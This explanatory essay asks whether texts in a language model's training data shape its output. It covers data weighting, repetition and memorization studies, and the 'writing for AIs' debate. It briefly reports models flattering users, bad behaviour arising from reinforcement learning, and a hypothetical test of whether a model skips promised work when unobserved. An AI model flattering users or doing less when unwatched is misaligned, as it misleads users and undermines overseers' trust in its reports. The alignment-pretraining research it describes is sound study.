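# Whether the texts a language model is trained on shape what it says, and how repetition and weighting affect this

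## How large a part of training one text is, and five ways it can show in the output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. Each token depends on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training the model on a very large body of text, including web pages, computer code, scientific papers, encyclopedias and books. The model's fluency and most of its general knowledge come from that text, but not every item necessarily leaves a visible mark. A single book is a minute part of a training corpus, which now runs to trillions of tokens.

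Whether one text can shape what a model writes matters to developers who choose the corpus and to authors who want their books to influence the models trained on them. Answering this requires measuring how large a part of training the text is. It also requires defining "shape", because a model can reproduce a page exactly and never apply its argument.

### From a page of text to a change in the weights

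Training rests on prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the token that does come next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Calculus supplies the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and the program moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In its simplest form the rule is:

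new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the average loss

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. A book's sentences change the same weights as everything else in the corpus, and no part of the model is reserved for that book. The changes tend to be larger where the model predicted badly, so stock phrases change the weights little compared with an unfamiliar claim.

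One update also covers far more than one text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Soofi S, in which each update averaged over 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 25 million tokens. A 100,000-word book, at roughly 130,000 tokens, would fill about 16 of those sequences. If shuffling put each sequence in a different update, each would make up 1/3,072 of its update, and the book would contribute to 16 of the 1,056,000 updates that produced the main version of the model.

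Developers divide training into stages. In pretraining, which uses by far the most text, the model learns to predict the next token across the broad corpus. Post-training then adapts it to tasks and users. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) lists the main methods as supervised finetuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter run on more selected text, between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with ordinary pretraining text. This phase is typically smaller than pretraining and larger than finetuning.

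According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the larger model in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining. For midtraining, the developers did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each and merged the resulting models. They then used another 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. These stages took about 47 days, and the first round of post-training took about nine more.

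Post-training can take as long as pretraining. The company Reflection pretrained its Beam model in under four weeks on 6,144 processors, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Training at that scale can change whatever the model learned from a book in pretraining before a user sees any output.

### How developers set a source's share

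If developers did not intervene, each source's share of training would be proportional to its length. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model that comes close to this. Its developers weighted each source by its size on disk and stopped after 0.89 of a pass through the data, so no document was repeated. Most developers intervene much more, starting by discarding some of the text.

The web material for Olmo 3 started as 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, bad formatting and languages other than English removed 84.6 per cent of them. Deduplication then removed repeated text in three steps. The first removed exact copies (67 per cent of what remained), the second removed near-copies (23 per cent of the rest), and the third removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more inside otherwise different documents. About 9.7 billion documents remained.

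Fifty websites may carry the same famous essay in full, but deduplication will cut the fifty copies to one or a few, so the essay's popularity no longer increases its exposure as it would in a raw crawl. Quotations shorter than about 75 words mostly remain after the last step, as do reviews and summaries, which restate a text in other words.

The Olmo 3 developers knew that removing duplicates discarded information, since the number of copies is a weak sign of quality. They later reintroduced repetition by using a classifier to score each page and drawing more heavily on the high scorers within each of 24 topics. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. The classifier's examples of quality were largely conversations with chatbots and a collection of plain-language explanations, with ordinary web text as the contrast.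 A demanding work of philosophy might score well or badly, and its standing among philosophers would not affect the score.

The last decision is the sampling weight, the fraction of training tokens that come from a given source. Together with the length of the run and the size of the source, it fixes the number of epochs, or full passes:

epochs = (weight × total training tokens) / source tokens

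*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) applies the same rule to experiments that mix a small, fact-rich dataset into web text. GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), is an older and better-known case. OpenAI published the model's full training mix for a run of 300 billion tokens, so readers can compare the formula's results with the reported number of passes over each dataset.

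| Source | Tokens in source | Weight | Passes by the formula | Passes OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages gathered from links) | 19 billion | 22% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The figures agree in most rows. The gap for Wikipedia comes from rounding, since 2.7 billion tokens would also be printed as 3 billion. For WebText2, however, even the most favourable rounding gives 3.3 passes instead of the printed 2.9, so one of the published figures for that source is probably slightly wrong.

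Books1 and Books2 had equal weight in GPT-3's training, although Books2 was more than four times as large. The model went through Books1 nearly twice. OpenAI repeated no text from a source until it had used the whole source, so more than half of Books2 never reached the model at all. The 16 per cent of training that came from books is therefore a poor guide to how often the model saw any one book. OpenAI gave Wikipedia about five times the share that its size alone would have given it, and Books1 more than three times, while it gave Books2 slightly less. It sampled more often from sources it judged to be of higher quality, and in return accepted a little overfitting, in which a model fits its training text more closely than new text.

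Practice is different now. Olmo 3's pretraining used 2.51 billion of the 3.69 billion available tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks (a collection of open textbooks). That is about 0.7 of a pass through them, and they made up 0.04 per cent of the mix. Code was repeated for about three passes, and a set of mathematical web pages for about four and a half. The mix lists no source of books except Wikibooks, so any other book would have to enter as a web page or a PDF.

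The developers chose these weights by training many very small models on different mixes, measuring each model on a set of test tasks, and fitting a statistical model to the results. They then picked the mix with the best predicted scores, capping repetition at roughly four to seven passes. Under this method, a source that doesn't improve performance on those tasks gets no extra weight, however much people may value it.

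*Olmo 3* also explains that it leaves small sources alone in pretraining because they may be too small to affect a model at that scale, and belong in midtraining. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) already records four passes over Wikipedia material in its largest midtraining mix, which has 300 billion tokens. *Does your data spark joy?* reports better benchmark scores from similarly increasing the share of specialised sources late in training.

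Other developers repeat text more throughout training. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.73 passes, with English web text at 1.51 and code at 2.32. In the Soofi S mix, an epoch count above one means the developers deliberately upweighted a source, and zero means they considered it but left it out. Training made 8.4 passes over one collection of high-scoring German web pages.

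Little has been published about how much of a model's training consists of books. The *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) describes a small model that went through one open collection of books six times, so the collection's 1.5 billion tokens became 9 billion tokens of training data. Only outside estimates exist for OpenAI's later models. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that books made up 6.8 per cent of the data for GPT-3.5 and 7.4 per cent for GPT-4o. The method infers these shares from the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. That vocabulary reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which may not have had the same proportions as the model's own training mix.

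### The share of a single book

A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens by the usual rule of thumb, but the rate varies with the tokenizer and the text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces counts for an OLMo 2 midtraining collection of 832.6 billion tokens and 739.8 billion words, or about 1.1 tokens per word. By those counts, the same book would be about 113,000 tokens, a difference that doesn't affect anything below.

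One pass over the book is about one part in 115 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Fifteen trillion is an illustrative round figure, and some current runs are longer. The book would be one part in 183 million of Beam's pretraining and one part in 205 million of Soofi S's full training.

Suppose the developers now give the book four passes. It then accounts for 520,000 tokens, or one part in 29 million. Each sentence has four exposures instead of one, but the book's share of training is still negligible. To raise that share to one per cent, the developers would need more than a million passes. Repeating a text can therefore multiply its exposures while adding very little to its share of training.

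The training stage and the number of books both affect the share of training more than a few extra passes do. In a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens, one pass over the book is about one part in 770,000, which is 150 times the share that one pass has in the 15-trillion-token corpus. Ten thousand books of this length, each with four passes, total 5.2 billion tokens. That is 0.035 per cent of the larger corpus, close to the share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the Olmo 3 mix. A book's ideas can also make up a larger share of the corpus than the book itself, if other people have reviewed it, summarised it and argued with it.

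### Five levels at which a text can show

Suppose the training corpus includes an invented book, *Unwitnessed Promises*, in which a philosopher argues that a promise binds just as strongly when the person who received it can never find out whether it was kept. The book could show in the model's output in five ways.

The most literal sign is that the model recites the book's own words. A tester gives the model the first fifty tokens of a paragraph and compares its continuation with the original. Short matches prove little, since set phrases and famous quotations would match anyway. Long exact matches are better evidence, especially if the model produces none for pages by the same author that were never in the corpus.

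Recall is the ability to answer questions about what the text says. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on "closed book" questions, which the model had to answer from its weights with no document to consult. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter format for simple facts, giving the model an opening such as "The capital city of France is" and checking whether it picks the right ending from a list. For the invented book, a tester might ask what the author concludes about promises to the dead and offer four answers, in wording the book does not use.

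A model that can recite a text may still be unable to recall its content when asked, because reciting and recalling draw on different predictions. Training on a paragraph raises the probability of each of its words given the words before it. A question about the paragraph may share few of those words, so it may not trigger the recitation. Conversely, a model trained on ten reviews of the book may explain the book's thesis well but be unable to continue any of its sentences.

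The third level is use, where the model applies the book's content in a task that does not mention the book. For example, suppose a museum assured a donor that it would never sell her paintings. She has since died without heirs, and the museum needs money for its roof. A model asked to write a memo to the trustees might apply the book's view that the donor's death is irrelevant to the museum's duty. Readers could compare memos from a model that trained on the book and a model that did not, without knowing which is which.

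A model that can recall all of *Unwitnessed Promises* may still fail here. Naming the book in a question makes its content a likely answer, but the museum's problem is also related to charity law, accounting and many other memos, and the model could draw on any of these to write a fluent next sentence.

Belief here means that the model treats the content as true and keeps doing so when challenged. This describes behaviour and makes no claim about an inner life. For example, to test whether a model believes that a promise still binds when nobody will ever know, a tester asks it directly, objects that breaking the promise would harm no one, rewords the question, asks what follows for a promise to a stranger, and counts how often the model's answer stays the same.

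A model's skilful use of an idea is poor evidence that the model believes it. A model can draft a good memo for either side of the museum's dispute, and much of what the corpus contains about a moral thesis may come from people who state it to reject it. Some models will also have learned in post-training to present both sides of any contested moral question, whatever their pretraining text favoured.

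The fifth way is conduct, meaning that the model acts as the text recommends. For example, a user asks the model to check 200 invoices one by one, and after the model agrees, the user mentions that nobody will look at the results again. The tester then reads the log to see how many invoices the model opened, and ignores what it says about promises. A model that endorses keeping promises in an essay may not keep this one, because a long clerical job that never uses the word "promise" is a very different kind of text to continue. Opening all 200 invoices doesn't prove that the philosopher's text had an effect either, since the model may have done so because post-training rewarded thorough work.

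So each of these tests needs a comparison with a model that did not train on the book. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a way to get one without repeating all of training. They take a saved copy of a model from partway through pretraining, edit or replace the relevant documents in the next stretch of data, train again over that stretch, and compare the result with the original. The difference is the effect of the edit, but the edited documents may not be the only cause of the behaviour. In their own experiments, the documents they could identify did not fully explain what the models could do. For *Unwitnessed Promises*, the edit would remove one copy of one book. Reviews, quotations and other books with the same thesis would still be in the corpus, and a model that kept its promises in both versions might have learned to do so from any of them.

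## The main views on whether writing in the training data shapes what models say

Most of the debate about whether a text can influence a model has not used comparisons of that kind. People call the subject "writing for AIs", which means writing partly for the language models that will train on the text. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay by Dan Kagan-Kans in The American Scholar, traces the idea to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for long pieces on the future of AI. ("Shoggoth" is a nickname for a large language model, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.) Economists, philosophers, programmers and AI researchers have since taken up the idea, and they disagree about what kind of influence is possible and how much.

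### Writing as a vote on future models

Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, warns that people who stop posting for fear of AI are erasing their facts, values, preferences and goals from later models. He would pay to have his website included in training data, and he uploads his source code with long explanations so that models become more useful for his own projects. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared writing to voting with tokens, and said that a value nobody has expressed online does not exist for the AI. But he also says that influence "rounds off to 0" for anyone outside a frontier lab or a handful of key roles.

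He thinks the timing favours people who write now. Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote, so an idea that gets into an early model could reach later ones through that model's output. Kagan-Kans thinks the crux is whether influence compounds from one generation to the next or dilutes as models rely more on their own reasoning. Adam Scholl, who works on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at the organisation Missing Measures, told him that dilution would leave a "rather uninspiring amount of influence". Gwern suggests that influence could compound but doesn't measure the effect.

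Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025) that persuading a language model even slightly would extend a writer's reach, because he uses models at least ten times as much as Google and expects many others to do the same. He advises people to make their work free to read and to cover many subjects, including what upsets them and what they treasure, so that later models could give their grandchildren a fair idea of what they thought. According to a New Yorker article quoted in *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen has followed his own advice by writing about his life from about age four to seven, so that future AI systems can produce a good biography of him.

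Cowen also suggests being nice to AIs, since models trained on human norms of reciprocity may favour writers who treat them as important. He calls this conjecture. Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, thinks it works no better than being nice to Google in the hope of a higher search ranking. That fits how training works, because a model learns to predict the words of a compliment to AI as it does any other text.

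Some academics would rather keep their work out of training sets, or at least be paid for its use. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes Craig Warmke of Northern Illinois University, who cannot see why an academic would prefer a $100 cheque to influence on the weights of widely used models. Such influence has motivated him and his coauthors since about 2023. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell agrees. He is glad for models to train on his work for the same reason he is glad to have readers, and he thinks people misrepresent him worse than models do. Another commenter accepts that training texts influence models but wants to withhold their own writing, which they consider good, because they would like people to trust models less.

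Gwern's evidence is anecdotal. He reports that models sometimes produce a "Gwern" character, a mentor who tends to appear when a conversation turns to the model's own nature. According to him, the pseudonymous writer Janus traces the character to Gwern's early, sympathetic writing about GPT-3. His other example is the journalist Kevin Roose, who published a conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Gwern says that current models treat Roose badly because the episode made him look like a liar who invades privacy. If that is right, text has affected how models treat a person as well as what they can recall about him. But the press discussed Roose's conversation at great length, and many people write about Gwern, so neither case isolates the effect of the original text.

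### What Gwern thinks is worth writing

In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern bases practical advice on this general case, though he labels the advice speculation. A text must get into a training corpus to have any effect, so he recommends plain web pages that a crawler can download, without login walls, blanket bans on AI crawlers or slow scripts. He warns against long quotations because deduplication might delete the whole essay that contains them. The risk is smaller with a method like Olmo 3's last deduplication step, which cuts only the repeated passage.

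He most values text that a model could not have predicted. He thinks news, politics and easily documented facts are hardly worth adding, because the corpus will have too much of them anyway. Odd incidents are worth more. Someone might care that a flock of tropical parrots surrounded a footsore tourist on the way to Coit Tower in San Francisco, but nobody needs another ordinary account of visiting the tower. He also recommends recording surprising tastes, the dead ends and plausible wrong answers on the way to a solution, and life in cultures that have left little writing. His ideal is a farmer's account of building a fence, written in an African language almost absent from the internet, that includes the materials that broke and the neighbours who eventually came to help. He ranks fiction low because he suspects that models keep what they learn from it separate from what they treat as fact.

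The preference for surprising text has some basis in how training works, since the weights tend to change most where the model predicted badly. His advice to put labels before examples also has some basis, because a model predicts a passage in order. An essay that quotes a false statement and corrects it afterwards trains the model to produce the false statement without a warning first.

However, few other documents will repeat a detail that no model could predict. The parrots may appear only once in trillions of tokens, and the model may retain nothing about them even though they were new to it.

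### Alexander's dilemma, and the case for post-training

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds the idea of writing for AIs muddling and sometimes creepy. His essay *Writing For The AIs* separates three aims: teaching models what one knows, persuading them of what one believes, and leaving enough writing for a later system to simulate the writer. He doesn't object to teaching for now. ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own old posts, and he would be pleased if it sent other people there too. But he expects that within a few years models will be able to review the evidence on a topic as well as he can.

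His main objection is that persuasive writing won't have much effect on a future model, because he expects post-training to settle the model's views. If he wrote a good argument for atheism and a model trained on it, he expects the company would still train the model to be neutral, because religion is too sensitive to leave to the corpus. Even without such a policy, he thinks whatever the company does train for will bring religious attitudes with it. For example, he says training for helpfulness seems to pull models towards Buddhism.

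Alexander then supposes that post-training does not settle the question. If the model takes a weighted average of all the religious opinion in its corpus, his essay will have almost no effect among thousands of years of writing on the subject. If the model reasons for itself, a superintelligent one will get far beyond anything the essay could add. Writing for AIs would have an effect only in a middle case, where a good essay outweighs a mass of forum comments and journal articles and still contributes something to the model's own reasoning. He asks what theory of AI motivation would produce that case.

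He does mention one way to beat the average, which is to publish 5,000 related novels. He calls this the Silverbook strategy. At 130,000 tokens each, the novels would total 650 million tokens, or about 0.004 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. That is roughly a tenth of the share that Wikipedia and Wikibooks had in the Olmo 3 mix.

Atheism, however, is close to the worst case for a writer trying to influence models, because so much text about it already exists. Gwern notes that his essay on writing for language models is probably a nontrivial percentage of everything online about that exact topic. A model also doesn't apply a single average of its training data to every question. Its answer to a question about promises to the dead will draw mainly on what it learned from similar text, so an essay on that subject can be a large part of the relevant text even if it is a negligible part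 of the corpus.

Gwern also responds to the other half of the dilemma. He told Patel that an AI "cannot eat ice cream for you", meaning that people have to decide for themselves which flavour they like. A superintelligent model might not need help with the arguments for atheism, but it can't learn about the parrots by reasoning alone. This is a good reply, but a limited one, because it shows how a text could add to what a model knows about people, while Alexander was asking whether a text could change what the model itself concludes.

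The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, gives a fuller argument that post-training decides how a model behaves. Critics had told the group that its stories of hostile AI might teach models to be hostile. In reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls pretraining a "minority influence" on a model's values and argues that any one story has very little effect. Its main example is Anthropic's model, Claude, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that post-training aimed for and very little like a robot from science fiction. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's concern for animals, which is greater than that of most people who write on the internet. The group usually traces Claude's unintended faults, such as flattering users, to what post-training rewarded.

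The group expects post-training to matter more as companies use a growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning, perhaps half by 2026. Beam's reinforcement learning already took more processor time than its pretraining. But the group says it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of computing to its influence on a model's values.

The Claude example supports the view that post-training can outweigh the corpus on the subjects it covers, but no developer can cover everything. If a model's post-training doesn't address whether a promise binds when its recipient can never check, it will counteract the influence of *Unwitnessed Promises* much less than that of an essay on atheism.

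Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, shares Alexander's doubt about shaping an AI's personality. He thinks it may be impossible, and expects the companies to take control of the process if it is possible. He writes for models anyway because he wants to reach people. He wants engineers who ask a chatbot about their work to come across his ideas, even if they never visit his site. A model can pass on one of these ideas, such as that controlling one's emotions matters at least as much as technical skill, without treating it as true.

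A text may not have to be in the training data to shape what a model says. Goedecke would be just as happy for a chatbot to find his posts through web search. But finding a text through search is not evidence that the text changed the model's weights, and Alexander's experience with ChatGPT may not be evidence of this either.

### Influence through other people's writing

In a comment on the Daily Nous post, Andrew Richmond argues that everyone in the debate is looking at the wrong text. Cowen influences what models write, he says, because he has influenced a huge number of people who cite, discuss and argue with him, and together they have written far more than he has published. Richmond therefore could not compete with Cowen for influence on economic thought by adding his own work to the training data. Except when users ask about an author by name or about a field in which the author is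 already very well known, Richmond thinks authors gain influence over models by trying to convince people that an idea is correct and important, rather than by aiming for that influence.

Goedecke extends this argument. He borrows Alexander's idea that a book is a "ritual object", an occasion for interviews and articles that lead the public to remember a single paragraph. Models train on the book, but also on much more text about it. His example is "glue work", the term Tanya Reilly popularised for the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Many more people know the term than her original talk, and GPT-5 uses it immediately when someone asks about coordination work.

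Training data can easily contain more text about a book than the book itself contains. Suppose 2,000 people each write 1,000 words about *Unwitnessed Promises*. Together they produce about 2.6 million tokens, twenty times the length of the book, and most of that text would survive deduplication. They will also connect the thesis to wills, engagements, museum gifts and other subjects that interest them, which gives a model many more contexts in which the thesis is a likely continuation.

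The model gets the public version of the idea this way. Goedecke complains that the papers behind engineers' debates often say the exact opposite of what people think they say. A model trained mainly on the debates could learn the popular error and repeat it fluently, even though the correct paper is in the same corpus.

Richmond's argument also conflicts with Gwern's advice to write down what nobody else has recorded. If Richmond is right, such a text will have almost no influence until other people take it up. The "glue work" example is consistent with Richmond's argument but does not prove it, because Reilly's talk and the many discussions of it could both be in the training data. To separate their effects, someone would have to train one model without the talk and another without the discussions.

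### Large doses of chosen documents

A developer, unlike an individual author, can decide how much of a given kind of text a model trains on. Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, thinks this can change the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) claim that training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave worse, text about well-behaved AI makes it behave better, and post-training weakens these effects without removing them. In an earlier summary of the work, Cam, Puria and colleagues (2025) urge companies to "pretrain for alignment, just as they do for capabilities".

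Geodesic Research has since become more cautious about how strong this effect is. It says that leading companies now use such techniques, but that the techniques are not a complete solution once a model goes through commercial post-training. Long reinforcement learning may itself create bad behaviour, so the organisation now studies how to prepare a model to resist it.

Anthropic's alignment researchers make a similar claim about Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report better behaviour after training on stories about AIs that act admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They say the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that when a model faces a situation its safety training does not cover, it falls back on what pretraining made likely. They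 also warn that a model could memorise the constitution without internalising it.

These claims are compatible with the view that a single text has a negligible effect. The AI Futures Project accepts that a million stories about cooperative AI might make models more cooperative, and says it would welcome that. It named Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as the only person it knew to be working on the idea, although *Claude is now alignment pretrained* lists several other writers who had discussed something like it. Gwern is more doubtful. He advises against planting texts as self-fulfilling prophecies, because models can usually detect when a document is not what it is presented as, but he allows that serious research might find a version that works.

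The experiments use far more text than most authors could produce. One of Anthropic's used 14 million tokens of stories, about as much text as 108 books of 100,000 words, all written to show AI acting on the same principles. A good result from that much text would be very little evidence about the effect of a single essay.

### A proposal to train models on great works

Alexander ends his post with a plan that falls between the single essay and the made-to-order document. A man he describes as having great connections with major companies wanted models to absorb several hundred classics of literature and moral thought, from the Torah to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit's 1984 book on ethics and personal identity. Some kind of alignment training would then get the models to internalise humanity's collective wisdom. Alexander spent half an hour arguing that this was a bad idea. The man said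 he would do it anyway and invited Alexander to recommend books, but Alexander could not think of any to add.

He does not list the arguments he made, but an earlier passage in the post suggests what troubled him. He had half hoped that a model able to imitate him would shift towards his values, but that prospect gave him the creeps too. He sees liberalism as promising a common framework of freedom, fairness, education and mutually beneficial trade, on which people can build whatever lives they like. In his view, an AI would already need that framework to consult people about their values at all, while his other convictions, by definition, should not be imposed on anyone. He wonders how far he wants his "dead hand" to reach into his descendants' lives, and whether he should be able to stop them writing bad poetry.

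That worry applies to any choice of books, but leaving the great works at their natural weight is also a choice. The Olmo 3 developers also decided which writing would count for more when they repeated the pages their classifier scored highly.

Three hundred great works of 130,000 tokens each come to 39 million tokens, nearly three times the 14 million in Anthropic's set of stories, so quantity alone does not rule out the plan. But those stories all show an AI putting the same principles into practice, while the great works contradict one another and very few of them describe how an AI should behave. A model could learn to discuss both the Torah and Parfit well without acting on either, and it isn't obvious what internalising both would look like.

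### Where the views part

Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. Giving great works more weight makes sense only if repetition has an effect that a single pass does not. One way to test Richmond's argument would be to train one model on twenty copies of a book and another on one copy and an equal amount of commentary, then see which applies the book's ideas more often.

The writers also need different things from a model. Cowen's grandchildren will ask what he thought, so the model only has to recall it. A chatbot that explains Goedecke's ideas on request does him little good unless it also raises them when an engineer describes a problem. Alexander's argument for atheism would succeed only if the model came to believe it, and a model can accurately learn from the same text how atheists argue without adopting their view.

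Geodesic and Anthropic claim that writing in the training data changes how models behave, so a model that only describes good behaviour well would not support their claim. They and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much of such a change survives post-training. Both sides could be partly right if the answer depends on whether post-training covered the situation being tested.

Gwern and Warmke disagree with almost everyone else about whether one text can matter. The answer depends on which of a model's outputs are measured. One book's effect will nearly always be close to zero when averaged over everything a model writes. It could be much larger on the few questions that the book addresses and hardly anyone else has written about, and a popular model may answer those questions for thousands of people.

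## How repetition and share decide whether a model remembers a text

The effect of repetition is easiest to look for in memorization, because a tester can compare a model's output with the training text word by word.

### Reciting a passage

In the standard test of recitation, the model continues a passage by choosing the most probable token at each step, and only an exact match with the original counts. Looser versions give partial credit for shared words, so they catch near-quotations but also count some coincidental matches.

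Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the share of passages a model can recite rises linearly with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies in the training data, and of the length of the prompt. Going from 2 copies to 20 therefore adds as much as going from 20 to 200, so each further copy adds less than the one before. Later work has built on this rule.

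A survey, *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), cites a finding that a model ten times as large recited 19 percentage points more of the test passages. A model with 1.3 billion weights recited 40 per cent of them. GPT-2, a model of the same size trained on different text, recited 6 per cent, so most of the 40 per cent came from training on the passages, not from guessing.

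When Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other families of models, the effect of model size held up well. The effect of copies was less regular, which they attributed to peculiarities of the training sets. Counting existing copies can also mislead, because text that appears 900 times on the web is often a licence or a stock notice, which would be easier to predict than a page of philosophy even without the repetition.

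### Passages inserted a known number of times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They trained models in pairs. One model in each pair trained only on web text, while the other trained on the same web text plus book passages, biographies and test questions, each inserted 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They held back some passages entirely for comparison. The models had about 1.2 or 8.3 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

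The book passages were each 1,000 characters long, or about 170 words, and came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. To keep the counts accurate, the researchers first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted material. The insertions made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus in total. Even 256 copies of a passage came to only about 60,000 tokens, or one part in 1.7 million of that corpus.

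One sensitive test uses the model's loss. It takes an inserted passage and a held-back passage at random and checks whether the inserted one has the lower loss. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and a score of 1 means that the inserted passage always has the lower loss. These are the scores for passages from little-read books, after training on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | 1.2 billion weights | 8.3 billion weights | 8.3 billion weights, no passages inserted |
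|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The model in the last column never trained on the passages, so its scores show how much the results can vary by chance. Compared with that variation, a single copy had no clear effect on either of the other models. Sixteen copies affected the larger model about as much as 64 affected the smaller one, which is a seventh of its size.

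A model's loss on a text can fall with fewer copies than the model needs to begin reciting it better. On passages from Wikipedia, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss after four copies, but its ability to continue a passage exactly from the first 50 tokens began to improve only at 16 copies. The models also began to prefer an inserted sentence to another with the same meaning after as few as four copies.

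With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens also remembered less on nearly every test than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Two corpus sizes are too few to establish an exact rule, but if only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 2,400 in 15 trillion, though a larger model would need fewer copies.

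The researchers also trained six of the smaller models with all the insertions confined to one half or one quarter of the run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model did not remember the passages. In versions of the models saved during training, memory of passages repeated 256 times rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then faded. Models remembered more when the insertions came in the last quarter than when the same number were spread over the whole run.

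Concentrating the copies in a quarter of the run also makes them four times as dense, which may explain part of that last result. Density cannot explain the difference between the first quarter and the last, because it was the same in both. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the run, so the training steps were smaller for the late copies, yet the model remembered more from them.

Wei and colleagues want models to remember less of the private and copyrighted text they are trained on, so they recommend using a larger corpus and putting sensitive text early in training. A developer who wants a model to remember a book would use a smaller corpus and put the book late. Midtraining meets both conditions, since it comes after pretraining and uses much less text.

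A model may reproduce even a well-remembered text only when given the right cue. The inserted biographies described invented people, with details such as a birthplace, a university and a long random identifier. When the prompt included the surrounding text, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens got the missing details right almost every time after training on 16 copies of a biography. When the prompt gave only the person's name, that model did much worse, and none of the models could produce the identifier.

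Wording mattered even more for test questions. The researchers inserted multiple-choice questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to, then tested the models on the same questions in a fill-in-the-blank format. With more copies, the models got better at reproducing the questions as written but slightly worse at answering them in the new format. Varied restatements can reduce this problem.

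### Which books a model can recite

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, tested full-length books on Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama models. They gave a model 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the original, then moved forward 30 tokens and repeated the test until the end of the book. They scored each comparison by dividing the number of distinct words the two versions shared by the total number of distinct words across both.

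One test covered nine books, using Llama 3.1 before post-training. The median score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* was 1, the maximum. Four others, including *Peter Pan* and *The Time Machine*, scored above 0.4, and the remaining four scored below 0.2. Two of those four were obscure works with a total of two ratings on the book review site Goodreads, where *Alice* has 413,400. Project Gutenberg released the other two after the training data's cutoff date.

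Starting from the first 500 tokens of *Alice* and then continuing from its own output, the earlier Llama 3 produced a close version of the entire book. This is a much harder test than the first, because the model no longer gets the correct text back after a mistake.

Across 32 books, the scores correlated at 0.5 with the number of Goodreads ratings. That figure comes from a version of Llama 3.1 that had been post-trained and then trained further, so it may not hold for the pretrained model. The usual assistant version reproduced almost nothing from the nine books.

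Popular books have more copies online, but people also write more about them, and either could help a model recite them. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues separated the two by inserting passages from Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100 the same number of times. They expected the models to remember the popular books better because the rest of the corpus probably contained more discussion of them. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger model.

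So Llama probably remembers *Alice* more because of the number of copies than because of the amount of discussion. Goodreads ratings are also only a rough guide to the number of copies. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* has only 344 ratings but was among the five books with high scores.

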